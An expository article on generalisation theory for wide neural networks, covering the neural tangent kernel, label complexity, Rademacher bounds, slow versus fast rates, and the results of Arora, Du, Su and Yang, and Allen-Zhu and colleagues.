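# Fast generalisation rates in overparameterised networks and the kernel norm of the target

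## Overparameterised networks, kernels and rates of learning

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict the label of an input, such as the name of the object in a photograph, from examples that come with the correct label. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, or parameters. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on the training examples and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. A network generalises if it also predicts well on inputs outside the training set.

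Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more trainable parameters than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Statisticians traditionally distrusted such models. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, note that most classical textbooks contain the rule of thumb that a model which fits noisy data too well will predict badly. Overparameterised networks often predict well anyway. For networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, mathematicians can explain why using a single number instead of the parameter count. This number depends on the training labels and on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

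### Networks that fit random labels

A simple experiment made the problem hard to ignore. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, which fall into ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 parameters. Without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard guards against overfitting, it classified all the training images correctly and 85.75% of the test images. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture and settings. The network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of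 the random labels.

The two CIFAR10 runs differed only in their labels. They had the same number of parameters, depth and optimiser, so none of these can account for the difference between 85.75% and 9.78%.

Classical generalisation bounds are too loose for overparameterised networks because they cover every function the network could compute. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) gives the typical form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between test error and training error is at most of order √((C + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of training examples and C is the complexity of the whole class of functions. For neural networks, a standard choice of C is the VC dimension, which grows at least linearly with the number of parameters. The Inception network had about 33 parameters per training image, so the bound is of order √33, which is uninformative because an error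 rate cannot exceed 1. A better measure of C would not solve the problem, because the class contains the network that fits random labels perfectly and predicts at chance, and the bound must hold for that network too.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a plain kernel method to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per training example. They did nothing to prevent overfitting, and the test error was 1.2%. Linear models with very many features therefore present the same puzzle as neural networks, and they are much easier to analyse.

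### A wide network as a linear model

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and θ₀ for the random starting weights. Near θ₀, calculus gives the approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x; θ₀) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weight changes θ − θ₀. It is ordinary linear regression, with the gradient φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) as a very long list of fixed features.

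Width makes the approximation good. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where the function max(0, z) is the ReLU, the signs aᵣ = ±1 are random and fixed, and training changes only the weight vectors wᵣ. If each neuron moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1. So a wide network can change its output by as much as the labels require while each neuron hardly moves, and very few neurons switch between their active and inactive sides. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the same happens at any depth if the learning rate is below a threshold. They also measured it in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers shrank like one over the square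 root of the width, and in the layers between like one over the width.

This regime is called training near initialisation, the kernel regime, or lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the last term in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, which attributes the effect to scale more than to parameter count. If the output of almost any smooth model is zero at initialisation and is multiplied by a large constant, the model trains like its linear approximation. Wide networks become lazy with the factor 1/√m above, but they need not with 1/m, because the neurons then move a distance that does not shrink with width.

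Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional image networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. Lee and colleagues found that linearised models tracked real networks closely, including a wide residual network. These results are compatible, because a network can stay close to its linear approximation and still be less accurate than one that has moved far from its starting point. Theorems about the kernel regime therefore explain how overparameterised models can generalise at all, but they may miss part of what makes the best networks perform well.

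### The neural tangent kernel and the Gram matrix

In a linear model everything depends on inner products of features. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave the inner product of network gradients its name:

H(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

A small gradient step on the example x′ changes a network's output at x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), H(x, x′). For a finite network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, and that it stays constant during training.

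For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network the limit has a closed form. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the neuron is active on x, and zero otherwise. The inner product of two gradients is therefore x·x′ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. For inputs of length 1, a random neuron is active on both with probability (π − arccos(x·x′))/2π, so

H(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / 2π.

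The Gram matrix H is the n-by-n table of kernel values for all pairs of the n training inputs. It is invertible as long as no two inputs are parallel, and its size does not depend on the number of neurons in the network.

### The exact fit that gradient descent reaches

The linear model can produce any function of the form b·φ(x), where b is the vector of weight changes. Different vectors may give the same function, so the kernel norm of a function f, written ‖f‖, is the length of the shortest b that produces it. The functions with finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent description. The kernel has eigenfunctions ψ₁, ψ₂, … with positive eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and a function Σ cⱼψⱼ has squared norm Σ cⱼ²/λⱼ. Even a small component along an eigenfunction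 with a tiny eigenvalue can therefore add a lot to the norm, and for common kernels such eigenfunctions tend to oscillate rapidly.

We run gradient descent on the squared error from b = 0 and assume that the network's starting output is zero. (If it is not, the argument applies to the labels minus the starting outputs.) Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training features φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so b always has the form Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Once training has fitted every label, b·φ(xⱼ) = yⱼ for each j. In matrix form this is Hα = y, so α = H⁻¹y.

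Any other exact fit is b + v for some v with v·φ(xᵢ) = 0 at every training input. Then v is perpendicular to b, and by Pythagoras ‖b + v‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖v‖². So gradient descent has found the shortest b that fits the data, although nothing in the algorithm mentions length. The resulting function, Σ αᵢH(x, xᵢ), is the minimum-norm interpolant. Its squared norm is

‖b‖² = αᵀHα = yᵀH⁻¹HH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

This number, the label complexity, is the squared kernel norm of the smallest function that fits the labels, and also the squared distance from the starting weights to the solution. *Splines and Operators* (2026) proves the formula for any Hilbert space and any finite set of independent linear constraints, so it is not specific to networks.

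Suppose next that the labels are free of noise and come from a target function f* in the RKHS, so that yᵢ = f*(xᵢ). The target is itself a function that fits the data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolant is the smallest such function, so

yᵀH⁻¹y ≤ ‖f*‖².

The inequality holds for every sample size and every placement of the inputs. More data can only raise the label complexity, since each new example adds a constraint on the fit, but cannot raise it above the bound set by the target.

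When the labels are independent random signs, the average label complexity yᵀH⁻¹y for the ReLU kernel grows at least in proportion to the sample size n. This average is the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of the Gram matrix H. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2, and the reciprocals of n positive numbers with that sum add up to at least 2n.

### Two points by hand

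Two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have x·x′ = 1/2 and arccos(1/2) = π/3, so the off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is (1/2)(2π/3)/(2π) = 1/6. The diagonal entries are 1/2. The eigenvalues are 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, for the direction (1, 1), and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, for the direction (1, −1).

Both label vectors have squared length 2. Equal labels, y = (1, 1), have label complexity 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3, and opposite labels, y = (1, −1), have 2 ÷ (1/3) = 6. The average over random signs is 4.5, just above the minimum of 2n = 4. Opposite labels have higher complexity because the function has to change sign between two inputs that are fairly similar under the kernel. This complexity grows as the inputs get closer. Both labellings have complexity 4 at 90 degrees, but at 10 degrees equal labels have about 2.1 and opposite labels about 57.

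This example also shows the ceiling on label complexity. Let the target be f*(x) = 2H(x, x₁), which has squared norm 4 · H(x₁, x₁) = 2 and gives the label 1 at x₁ and 1/3 at x₂. A sample containing only x₂ has label complexity (1/9) ÷ (1/2) = 2/9. Adding x₁ raises the label complexity to exactly 2, the squared norm of the target, and adding more inputs labelled by the same target doesn't change it.

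### From a small norm to a small test error

A small norm is useful because functions of small norm cannot match noise. Rademacher complexity makes this precise. Attach an independent random sign εᵢ = ±1 to each training input, find the function in a class F whose values agree best with the signs, and average over the signs:

R(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σ εᵢf(xᵢ) ].

For a loss between 0 and 1 that never changes faster than the prediction does, a standard theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, test loss exceeds training loss by at most 2R(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) for every function in F simultaneously. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that their experiment nearly measures R(F) for the class of all functions a network can compute. The result is close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative, since the gap can never exceed 1 anyway.

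Restrict the class to functions of kernel norm at most B and the answer changes. For such a function, Σ εᵢf(xᵢ) = b · Σ εᵢφ(xᵢ), which is at most B times the length of Σ εᵢφ(xᵢ). On average the cross terms in the squared length cancel, because the signs are independent, and what remains is Σ H(xᵢ, xᵢ) = n/2 for the ReLU kernel. Dividing by n gives

R ≤ B/√(2n).

The basic bound in this subject is the norm divided by the square root of the sample size, and the number of parameters does not appear in it. For the two points above and B = 1, the bound is 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.493.

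The bound depends on the norm of the function that training finds, B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y). If the labels come from a target f* with finite norm, B is at most ‖f*‖ and the bound shrinks like 1/√n. If the labels are random signs, B² is on average at least 2n, and the bound stays around 1 or above however large the sample. For the same model and inputs, the bound therefore gives a useful guarantee only for the first kind of labels, a distinction that a parameter count cannot make. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to ReLU networks of large finite width, with a bound that does not contain the width.

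Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that classical theorems tie good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, whereas newer explanations like these appeal to the simplicity of a single model, such as its low norm, without a theorem linking that simplicity to generalisation. This objection is only partly right in the kernel regime, because the functions of norm at most B form a class and the Rademacher bound is a theorem about that class. But the bound helps only when some function of small norm fits the labels exactly. This is an assumption about the data, and choosing the minimum-norm fit does not guarantee it.

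The norm also does not rank one kernel against another. Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum-norm solution on raw MNIST images had a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390, yet the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. The bound accounts for part of this mismatch because it multiplies the norm by the typical length of the feature vectors, which preprocessing also changes. Label complexity is most reliable for comparing sets of labels under one fixed kernel.

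### Slow and fast rates

When labels are noisy, even the best possible predictor makes errors. Theorists therefore study the excess risk, which is the expected loss on new data minus the smallest expected loss any predictor could reach. A bound on the excess risk has a slow rate if it falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and a fast rate if it falls faster, typically like 1/n.

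A fast bound guarantees a small error ε with far fewer samples than a slow one. Suppose the squared norm of the target is M = 3 and all constants are 1. The slow bound √(M/n) reaches ε at n = M/ε² = 3/ε², and the fast bound M/n reaches it at n = M/ε = 3/ε.

| Target error | Examples needed, slow rate | Examples needed, fast rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |

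Halving the error takes four times the data at the slow rate and twice the data at the fast one.

Fast rates are possible because small losses fluctuate less. If a fixed classifier has a true error rate of one half, its error rate on n fresh examples typically differs from that by about 1/(2√n), which is slow-rate behaviour. If its true error rate is ε, it gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). A fixed classifier that makes no mistakes on n examples therefore has a true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A trained network's weights depend on the sample, so a proof must also control the complexity of the class from which training picks. The Rademacher argument above does this without using the smallness of the loss, so it gives only a 1/√n rate.

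Faster rates require extra structure: labels without noise, a margin between two classes, or a loss with a favourable shape. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) connects fast rates with strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It uses the term "optimistic" for the rates that smooth losses allow, where the bound improves as the problem gets easier. In noisy regression the exponent of n is usually below 1, and depends on how smooth the target is relative to the kernel (the source condition) and how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay (the capacity condition).

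Rates are comparable only for the same loss. The average absolute error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, so a squared error that falls like 1/n guarantees an absolute error that falls at least as fast as 1/√n. A fast rate in squared error and a slow rate in absolute error can therefore describe the same predictor. In classification with labels of ±1, however, a prediction of the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the misclassification rate is never larger than the average squared error, and a 1/n bound on the squared error also bounds the misclassification rate.

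## A two-layer ReLU network fitted to arbitrary labels

The bound B/√(2n) holds for a linear model, and a ReLU network of finite width is only approximately linear. Arora and colleagues proved that the approximation adds almost nothing to the bound if the network is wide enough. They studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and fixed output signs aᵣ, trained on n inputs of length 1 with labels between −1 and 1. The entries of each weight vector wᵣ are initially Gaussian with standard deviation κ, and gradient descent with learning rate η trains these vectors on the squared error ½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

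Take any loss that lies between 0 and 1, is zero for a correct prediction, and never changes faster than the prediction does. Let λ₀ be a positive number that the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix H exceeds with high probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the starting weights, the trained network's expected loss on new data is at most

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n)).

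The theorem has three conditions. The starting scale κ must be at most of order λ₀δ/n. The width m must be at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ. The number of training steps must be at least of order log(n/δ)/(ηλ₀). The width doesn't appear in the bound, and λ₀ appears only inside a logarithm.

Gradient descent minimises squared error, but the guarantee can cover other losses, such as absolute error cut off at 1. For classification with labels of ±1, it covers the ramp loss, which equals 1 when the prediction has the wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as the prediction reaches the label. The average ramp loss is never smaller than the misclassification rate, so the same expression bounds that rate too.

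The theorem makes no assumption about where the labels come from, so they can be correct, random or chosen by an adversary. The bound depends on them only through the label complexity yᵀH⁻¹y.

### Why gradient descent fits every label

The proof starts from a convergence theorem by Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Write u(k) for the vector of the network's n predictions after k steps. If κ = 1, the width is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and η is of order λ₀/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ

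‖y − u(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖y − u(0)‖².

The training error goes to zero exponentially fast for any bounded labels, as long as the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

The difficulty is that the network's Gram matrix changes during training, because neurons switch between active and inactive. Du and colleagues control this change with three estimates, which are simplest for infinitesimally small steps. If the smallest eigenvalue of the current Gram matrix stays above λ₀/2, the residual decays exponentially, and adding up the gradients shows that no neuron's weight vector moves further than √n ‖y − u(0)‖/(λ₀√m). This distance is of order n/(λ₀√(δm)), since ‖y − u(0)‖ is of order √(n/δ). A neuron whose weights move at most R can switch for the input xᵢ only if |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ| < R at the start, which has probability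 at most about 0.8R. If few neurons switch, the Gram matrix changes by at most order n²R/δ, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 as long as R is below a small multiple of δλ₀/n². Keeping the distance moved below that threshold requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The Gram matrix is stable while the weights stay close to their initial values, and the weights stay close while the Gram matrix is stable. A proof by contradiction avoids this circularity. If either property failed, there would be a first moment of failure, but neither property can fail before the other.

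Du and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random points of a 1,000-dimensional sphere with random Gaussian labels. As the proof predicts, wider networks converged faster, a smaller share of their neurons switched on or off, and each neuron's weights moved less. But the proof requires a width far larger than those used in practice. For 10,000 examples, the n⁶ factor alone is 10²⁴, while Arora and colleagues used 10,000 neurons in their image experiments.

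### The residual after k steps

Du and colleagues' rate is the same for every label vector, so it can't separate good labels from bad ones. Arora and colleagues followed the residual more closely. In a wide network the Gram matrix hardly moves, so each step multiplies the residual by nearly the same matrix:

u(k+1) − y ≈ (I − ηH)(u(k) − y).

If the starting outputs are close to zero, it follows that u(k) − y ≈ −(I − ηH)ᵏ y. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of H and λ₁, …, λₙ their eigenvalues. The part of y along vᵢ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλᵢ at every step, so

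‖y − u(k)‖² ≈ Σ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)².

Gradient descent quickly fits labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and is slower to fit labels along those with small eigenvalues. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. With η = 1, the residual of two equal labels shrinks to a third at each step and drops below 1% of its starting size after 5 steps, while the residual of two opposite labels takes 12 steps. Arora and colleagues use this dependence on the eigenvalues to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones.

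For a real network the formula has two errors. The starting outputs are not exactly zero, which adds a term of order √n κ/δ, so κ has to be small. The Gram matrix also drifts, which adds a term of order n^(7/2)/(√m λ₀²κδ²), so m has to be large. This second term has κ in the denominator because a neuron with small starting weights switches on or off more easily. Reducing κ therefore requires a wider network.

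### How far the weights travel

Put the gradient features φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) into the columns of a matrix Z, so that ZᵀZ = H. One step changes the weights by −ηZ(u(k) − y), which is approximately ηZ(I − ηH)ᵏy. The steps form a geometric series, and η Σ (I − ηH)ᵏ = H⁻¹. The total displacement is therefore ZH⁻¹y, and its squared length is

yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

This agrees with the minimum-norm calculation for the linear model, but it is derived from the path of gradient descent, so it also covers training that stops early. After K steps, the factor 1/λᵢ in H⁻¹ is replaced by the smaller (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᴷ)/λᵢ, so the weights are never further than √(yᵀH⁻¹y) from their start, apart from error terms that vanish as κ shrinks and m grows.

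The proof measures this distance from the starting weights rather than from zero, which matters because the total length of the starting weights grows with width. That length is about κ√(md), where d is the number of input coordinates. For m = 10,000, d = 784 and κ = 0.01 it is 28, and for a network a hundred times as wide it is 280. A bound based on the size of the weights would therefore get worse with width. The displacement does not grow, because a wider network spreads the same total movement over more neurons.

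### A complexity that does not grow with width

Consider all networks in which each neuron is within R of its starting position and the total displacement is at most B. If no neuron ever switched, the network would be linear in its weights and the Rademacher complexity of this class would be at most about B/√(2n). The switching neurons are the only obstacle. At most about a fraction R/κ of the neurons start close enough to the boundary to switch on a given input, and each of them can push the output at most 2R/√m away from the linear formula. Together they contribute m · (R/κ) · (2R/√m) = 2R²√m/κ. The precise bound that Arora and colleagues prove is

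(B/√(2n)) · (1 + (2 log(2/δ)/m)^(1/4)) + 2R²√m/κ + R√(2 log(2/δ)).

The distance R shrinks like 1/√m, so 2R²√m/κ does too. Every term that contains the width therefore shrinks as the network gets wider.

The Rademacher theorem requires a class chosen before anyone sees the data, but B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) depends on the data. Arora and colleagues therefore apply the theorem simultaneously to B = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to order √(n/λ₀), and then use the smallest of these integers that is at least √(yᵀH⁻¹y). This adds the logarithm in the final bound. By then the training loss is at most 1/√n, and twice the complexity is 2√(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)) = √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), which is the leading term of the theorem's bound.

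### Which targets the network learns

The bound falls like 1/√n for every target of finite kernel norm, and which functions have a finite norm can be read off the kernel. Write t = x·x′ for two inputs of length 1. Since π − arccos t = π/2 + arcsin t,

H(x, x′) = t/4 + (t · arcsin t)/2π = t/4 + (1/2π)(t² + t⁴/6 + 3t⁶/40 + …).

A term c·tᵖ is the inner product of two feature vectors, each listing √c times every product of p input coordinates. The function α(β·x)ᵖ is linear in these features, with a coefficient vector of length |α|‖β‖ᵖ/√c. The function's squared kernel norm is therefore at most α²‖β‖²ᵖ/c.

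Arora and colleagues prove the same thing by comparing the Gram matrix with one term of the series at a time, and they round the constants into a single rule. If yᵢ = α(β·xᵢ)ᵖ with p = 1 or p even, then

√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ.

If we ignore the logarithmic term and set α and ‖β‖ to 1, the test loss is at most √(18p²/n). This bound reaches 0.1 at n = 1,800p² samples, which is 1,800 for a linear target and 7,200 for a quadratic one. Using the series itself gives smaller sample sizes.

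| Degree p | Coefficient c of tᵖ | Squared norm at most 1/c | Samples for error 0.1, from 1/c | Samples for error 0.1, from the 3p rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 4.0 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 6.3 | 1,257 | 7,200 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 37.7 | 7,540 | 28,800 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 83.8 | 16,755 | 64,800 |

The logarithmic term is not small at these sample sizes. With a constant of 1 in front (the theorem leaves it unspecified), λ₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it would add about 0.09 at n = 1,800. The bound also depends on the input dimension d through the norm of the target, although it does not contain the network's width. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, β·x is typically about ‖β‖/√d, so for ‖β‖ = 1 and d above about 64, a network that always predicts zero already has an average absolute error below 0.1. Labels of typical size s need ‖β‖ = s√d, which makes the squared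 norm of a linear target 4s²d. The required sample size then grows in proportion to d for a linear target and to d² for a quadratic one.

Kernel norms obey the triangle inequality, so sums of learnable functions are learnable. For such sums, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 Σⱼ pⱼ|αⱼ|‖βⱼ‖^(pⱼ). This covers two-layer networks with polynomial activations of even degree, and also infinite series. For cos(β·x) − 1 the bound is 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖, which gives about 2,500 samples for an error of 0.1 at ‖β‖ = 1 and about 250 million at ‖β‖ = 5. The class of learnable functions is broad, but the number of samples needed under this bound grows exponentially with the target's frequency.

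All these sample sizes grow like 1/ε², the slow rate, although noise-free labels also allow a squared error that falls like 1/n.

### Why odd degrees above one are missing

The series for H contains t and the even powers of t, but no t³ or t⁵. The reason is the shape of the ReLU. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the network satisfies

f(x) − f(−x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ wᵣ·x,

which is a linear function of x for any weights at all. A cubic target (β·x)³ has f*(x) − f*(−x) = 2(β·x)³, which is not linear. So this network can't approximate a cubic target on the whole sphere, however wide it is and however long it trains. The restriction comes from the architecture and would remain outside the kernel regime.

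Gradient descent can still fit cubic labels exactly on a finite sample with no two parallel inputs. But for inputs spread over the whole sphere, the test loss can't go to zero, so the bound can't either, and yᵀH⁻¹y has to grow in proportion to n. In this case the label complexity correctly indicates that the network cannot represent the target.

Bias terms, which are constants added to each neuron's input, remove the gap. Adding a bias amounts to appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, which replaces t by t + 1 in the kernel and doubles the squared length of the inputs. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, write the result as

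K(x, x′) = ((t + 1)/2π) · (π − arccos((t + 1)/2)).

Expanding (t + 1)⁴, (t + 1)⁶ and so on produces every power of t with a positive coefficient. The coefficient of t³ is about 0.0255, so (β·x)³ with ‖β‖ = 1 has a squared norm of at most about 39, close to the value for degree 4 without biases. Su and Yang proved that all eigenvalues of this kernel are positive for uniform data on the sphere, so polynomials of every degree have finite norm.

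### Random labels and noisy labels

If the labels are independent random signs, the average label complexity equals the trace of H⁻¹, which is at least 2n. The leading term of the bound is then at least about √(2 · 2n/n) = 2 for every sample size, so the bound is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. This is unavoidable because no method can predict random signs on new inputs.

The minimum of 2n requires all the eigenvalues to equal 1/2, which happens for orthogonal inputs. Real inputs resemble each other, so a few eigenvalues account for most of the total of n/2. If ten eigenvalues make up 90% of the trace, the remaining ones share n/20, their reciprocals add up to about 20n, and the leading term is about 6.3.

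The same calculation applies to moderate noise. Let yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the ξᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The cross terms vanish on average, and the noise adds σ² tr(H⁻¹), which is at least 2σ²n. The target contributes at most ‖f*‖² for any n, but the noise contribution grows with n, so the leading term never falls below about 2σ.

A few wrong labels are enough to make the bound weak for classification. If each ±1 label flips independently with probability q, the flips have variance 4q(1 − q), so the average label complexity is at least 8q(1 − q)n and the leading term is at least about 4√(q(1 − q)). With 1% of labels flipped, the leading term is at least about 0.4, although a perfect classifier would disagree with only 1% of new labels. The bound exceeds 1 once about 6.7% of labels are flipped.

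This is a limitation of the bound, and the network itself may do much better. The theorem concerns a network that has fitted every label, including the noise, and the bound includes the full value of yᵀH⁻¹y, as if the noise had damaged predictions everywhere. Fitting noisy labels exactly can do almost no harm or ruin the predictions, depending on the kernel and the data, and yᵀH⁻¹y does not distinguish these cases.

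### Su and Yang's objections

Su and Yang criticised both the convergence theorem and the test bound for their behaviour as the sample grows. They divide the Gram matrix by n because the eigenvalues of H/n converge to limits that depend only on the input distribution. These limits, in decreasing order, tend to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of H/n tends to zero as n grows. The trace also proves this, since the n eigenvalues add up to 1/2 and the smallest is therefore at most 1/(2n). The convergence speed that Du and colleagues guarantee depends on this eigenvalue, so the guarantee becomes arbitrarily weak as the data set grows.

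The smallest eigenvalue depends on the input dimension. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) shows that when both layers are trained and the n inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalised matrix lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms. The upper limit also applies when only the first layer is trained, since training the second can only raise the eigenvalues. In three dimensions λ₀ is therefore at most of order 1/n, and the width condition n⁶/λ₀⁴ becomes at least n¹⁰. The eigenvalue need not shrink if the dimension grows with the sample. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) proves that for deep ReLU networks with all layers trained, and inputs of length about √d, the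 smallest eigenvalue stays of order d as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. For inputs rescaled to length 1, this is a constant.

Su and Yang object that nobody had shown the test bound to shrink with n. They take a label vector y of length √n that points along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. The leading term of the bound is then √(2/λ_min). This term is at least 2, because λ_min is at most 1/2, and in three dimensions it grows at least like √n.

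Both objections are correct for arbitrary labels, but they rely on labels that a target of finite kernel norm never produces. In the eigenbasis of H, the inequality yᵀH⁻¹y ≤ ‖f*‖² becomes Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ ≤ ‖f*‖², so (vᵢ·y)² ≤ λᵢ‖f*‖² for each i. The labels therefore have almost no component along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue, and the test bound falls like ‖f*‖√(2/n) however small the smallest eigenvalue is.

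The inequality also answers the point about training speed, at least for the linear model. With η = 2/n, the squared residual after k steps is at most ‖f*‖² times the largest value of λ(1 − ηλ)²ᵏ, and this value is at most n/(4ek), where e ≈ 2.718. Dividing by n gives a mean squared training error of at most

‖f*‖²/(4ek),

with no n and no λ_min in it. For a linear target with ‖β‖ = 1 the bound is about 0.37/k, so 37 steps bring the mean squared training error down to 0.01 for any number of examples. The decay is no longer exponential, because the components along small eigenvalues really do take long to fit, but they are too small to matter.

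### A width of order n log n

Su and Yang's own alternative drops the smallest eigenvalue from the analysis. They assume that the target lies in finitely many eigenspaces of the kernel, and they pair up the starting neurons with opposite signs so that the network's output starts at exactly zero. With a width of order n log n, the root-mean-square training error after t steps is at most

(1 − ¾λ)ᵗ + C/√n,

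where λ is the smallest of the kernel eigenvalues that the target involves and C depends on the gap to the next eigenvalue and on the failure probability. The rate of decay depends only on the target and the input distribution. Polynomials on uniform spherical data satisfy the assumption, if the network has bias terms. For 10,000 examples n log n is about 92,000, against 10²⁴ for n⁶.

Su and Yang can use a smaller width because they place a weaker condition on the Gram matrix. Du and colleagues need the matrix to stay invertible until the fit is exact, so its drift has to stay below λ₀. Su and Yang stop after about log n steps and accept a training error of order 1/√n, so the drift only has to stay below 1/√n. The drift is of order 1/√m, so a width m of order n is enough, up to logarithms.

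The result treats the input dimension as a constant, and its hidden constants include eigenvalue gaps that shrink quickly as the degree rises. It also bounds only the training error. Su and Yang did not carry out the Rademacher step, but it would probably still work at this width. If each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m from a start with κ = 1, the switching term 2R²√m/κ is of order 1/√m, which is again below 1/√n.

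### The smoothness that Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang require

A few months before Arora and colleagues, Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) proved a different kind of guarantee for the same type of network in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. They compare the trained network with the best function in a class of small target networks, whose neurons compute φ(w·x) for a smooth activation φ(z) = Σ cᵢzⁱ. If the best target network has expected loss OPT, stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, reaches an expected loss of at most OPT + ε.

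Two measures of φ control the cost. For targets with unit weights, the number of samples depends on

C Σ (i + 1)^1.75 |cᵢ|,

where C is a large constant (they suggest 10⁴), and the width depends on

Σ (Cⁱ + (C√(log(1/ε)/i))ⁱ) |cᵢ|.

The sample measure is mild. For a fixed target, the number of samples grows like 1/ε² and depends only logarithmically on the width. The width measure is far stricter because its factor Cⁱ grows exponentially with the degree i. Arora and colleagues' corresponding quantity is 3 Σ i|cᵢ|, and their width condition does not depend on the target.

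Arora and colleagues illustrate the difference with φ(z) = z · arctan(z/2), whose coefficients fall only like 4⁻ʲ at degree 2j. Their sum is about 3.6, which gives roughly 2,700 samples for an error of 0.1. The width measure of Allen-Zhu and colleagues is infinite for this function. It is also infinite for tanh, which they handle by cutting off the power series at a degree of order log(1/ε). This changes the target by at most ε and leaves a width polynomial in 1/ε. The same cut works for z · arctan(z/2), so the infinite measure is a smaller problem than it looks. The two results still differ in how wide the network has to be, but both require far wider networks than people train.

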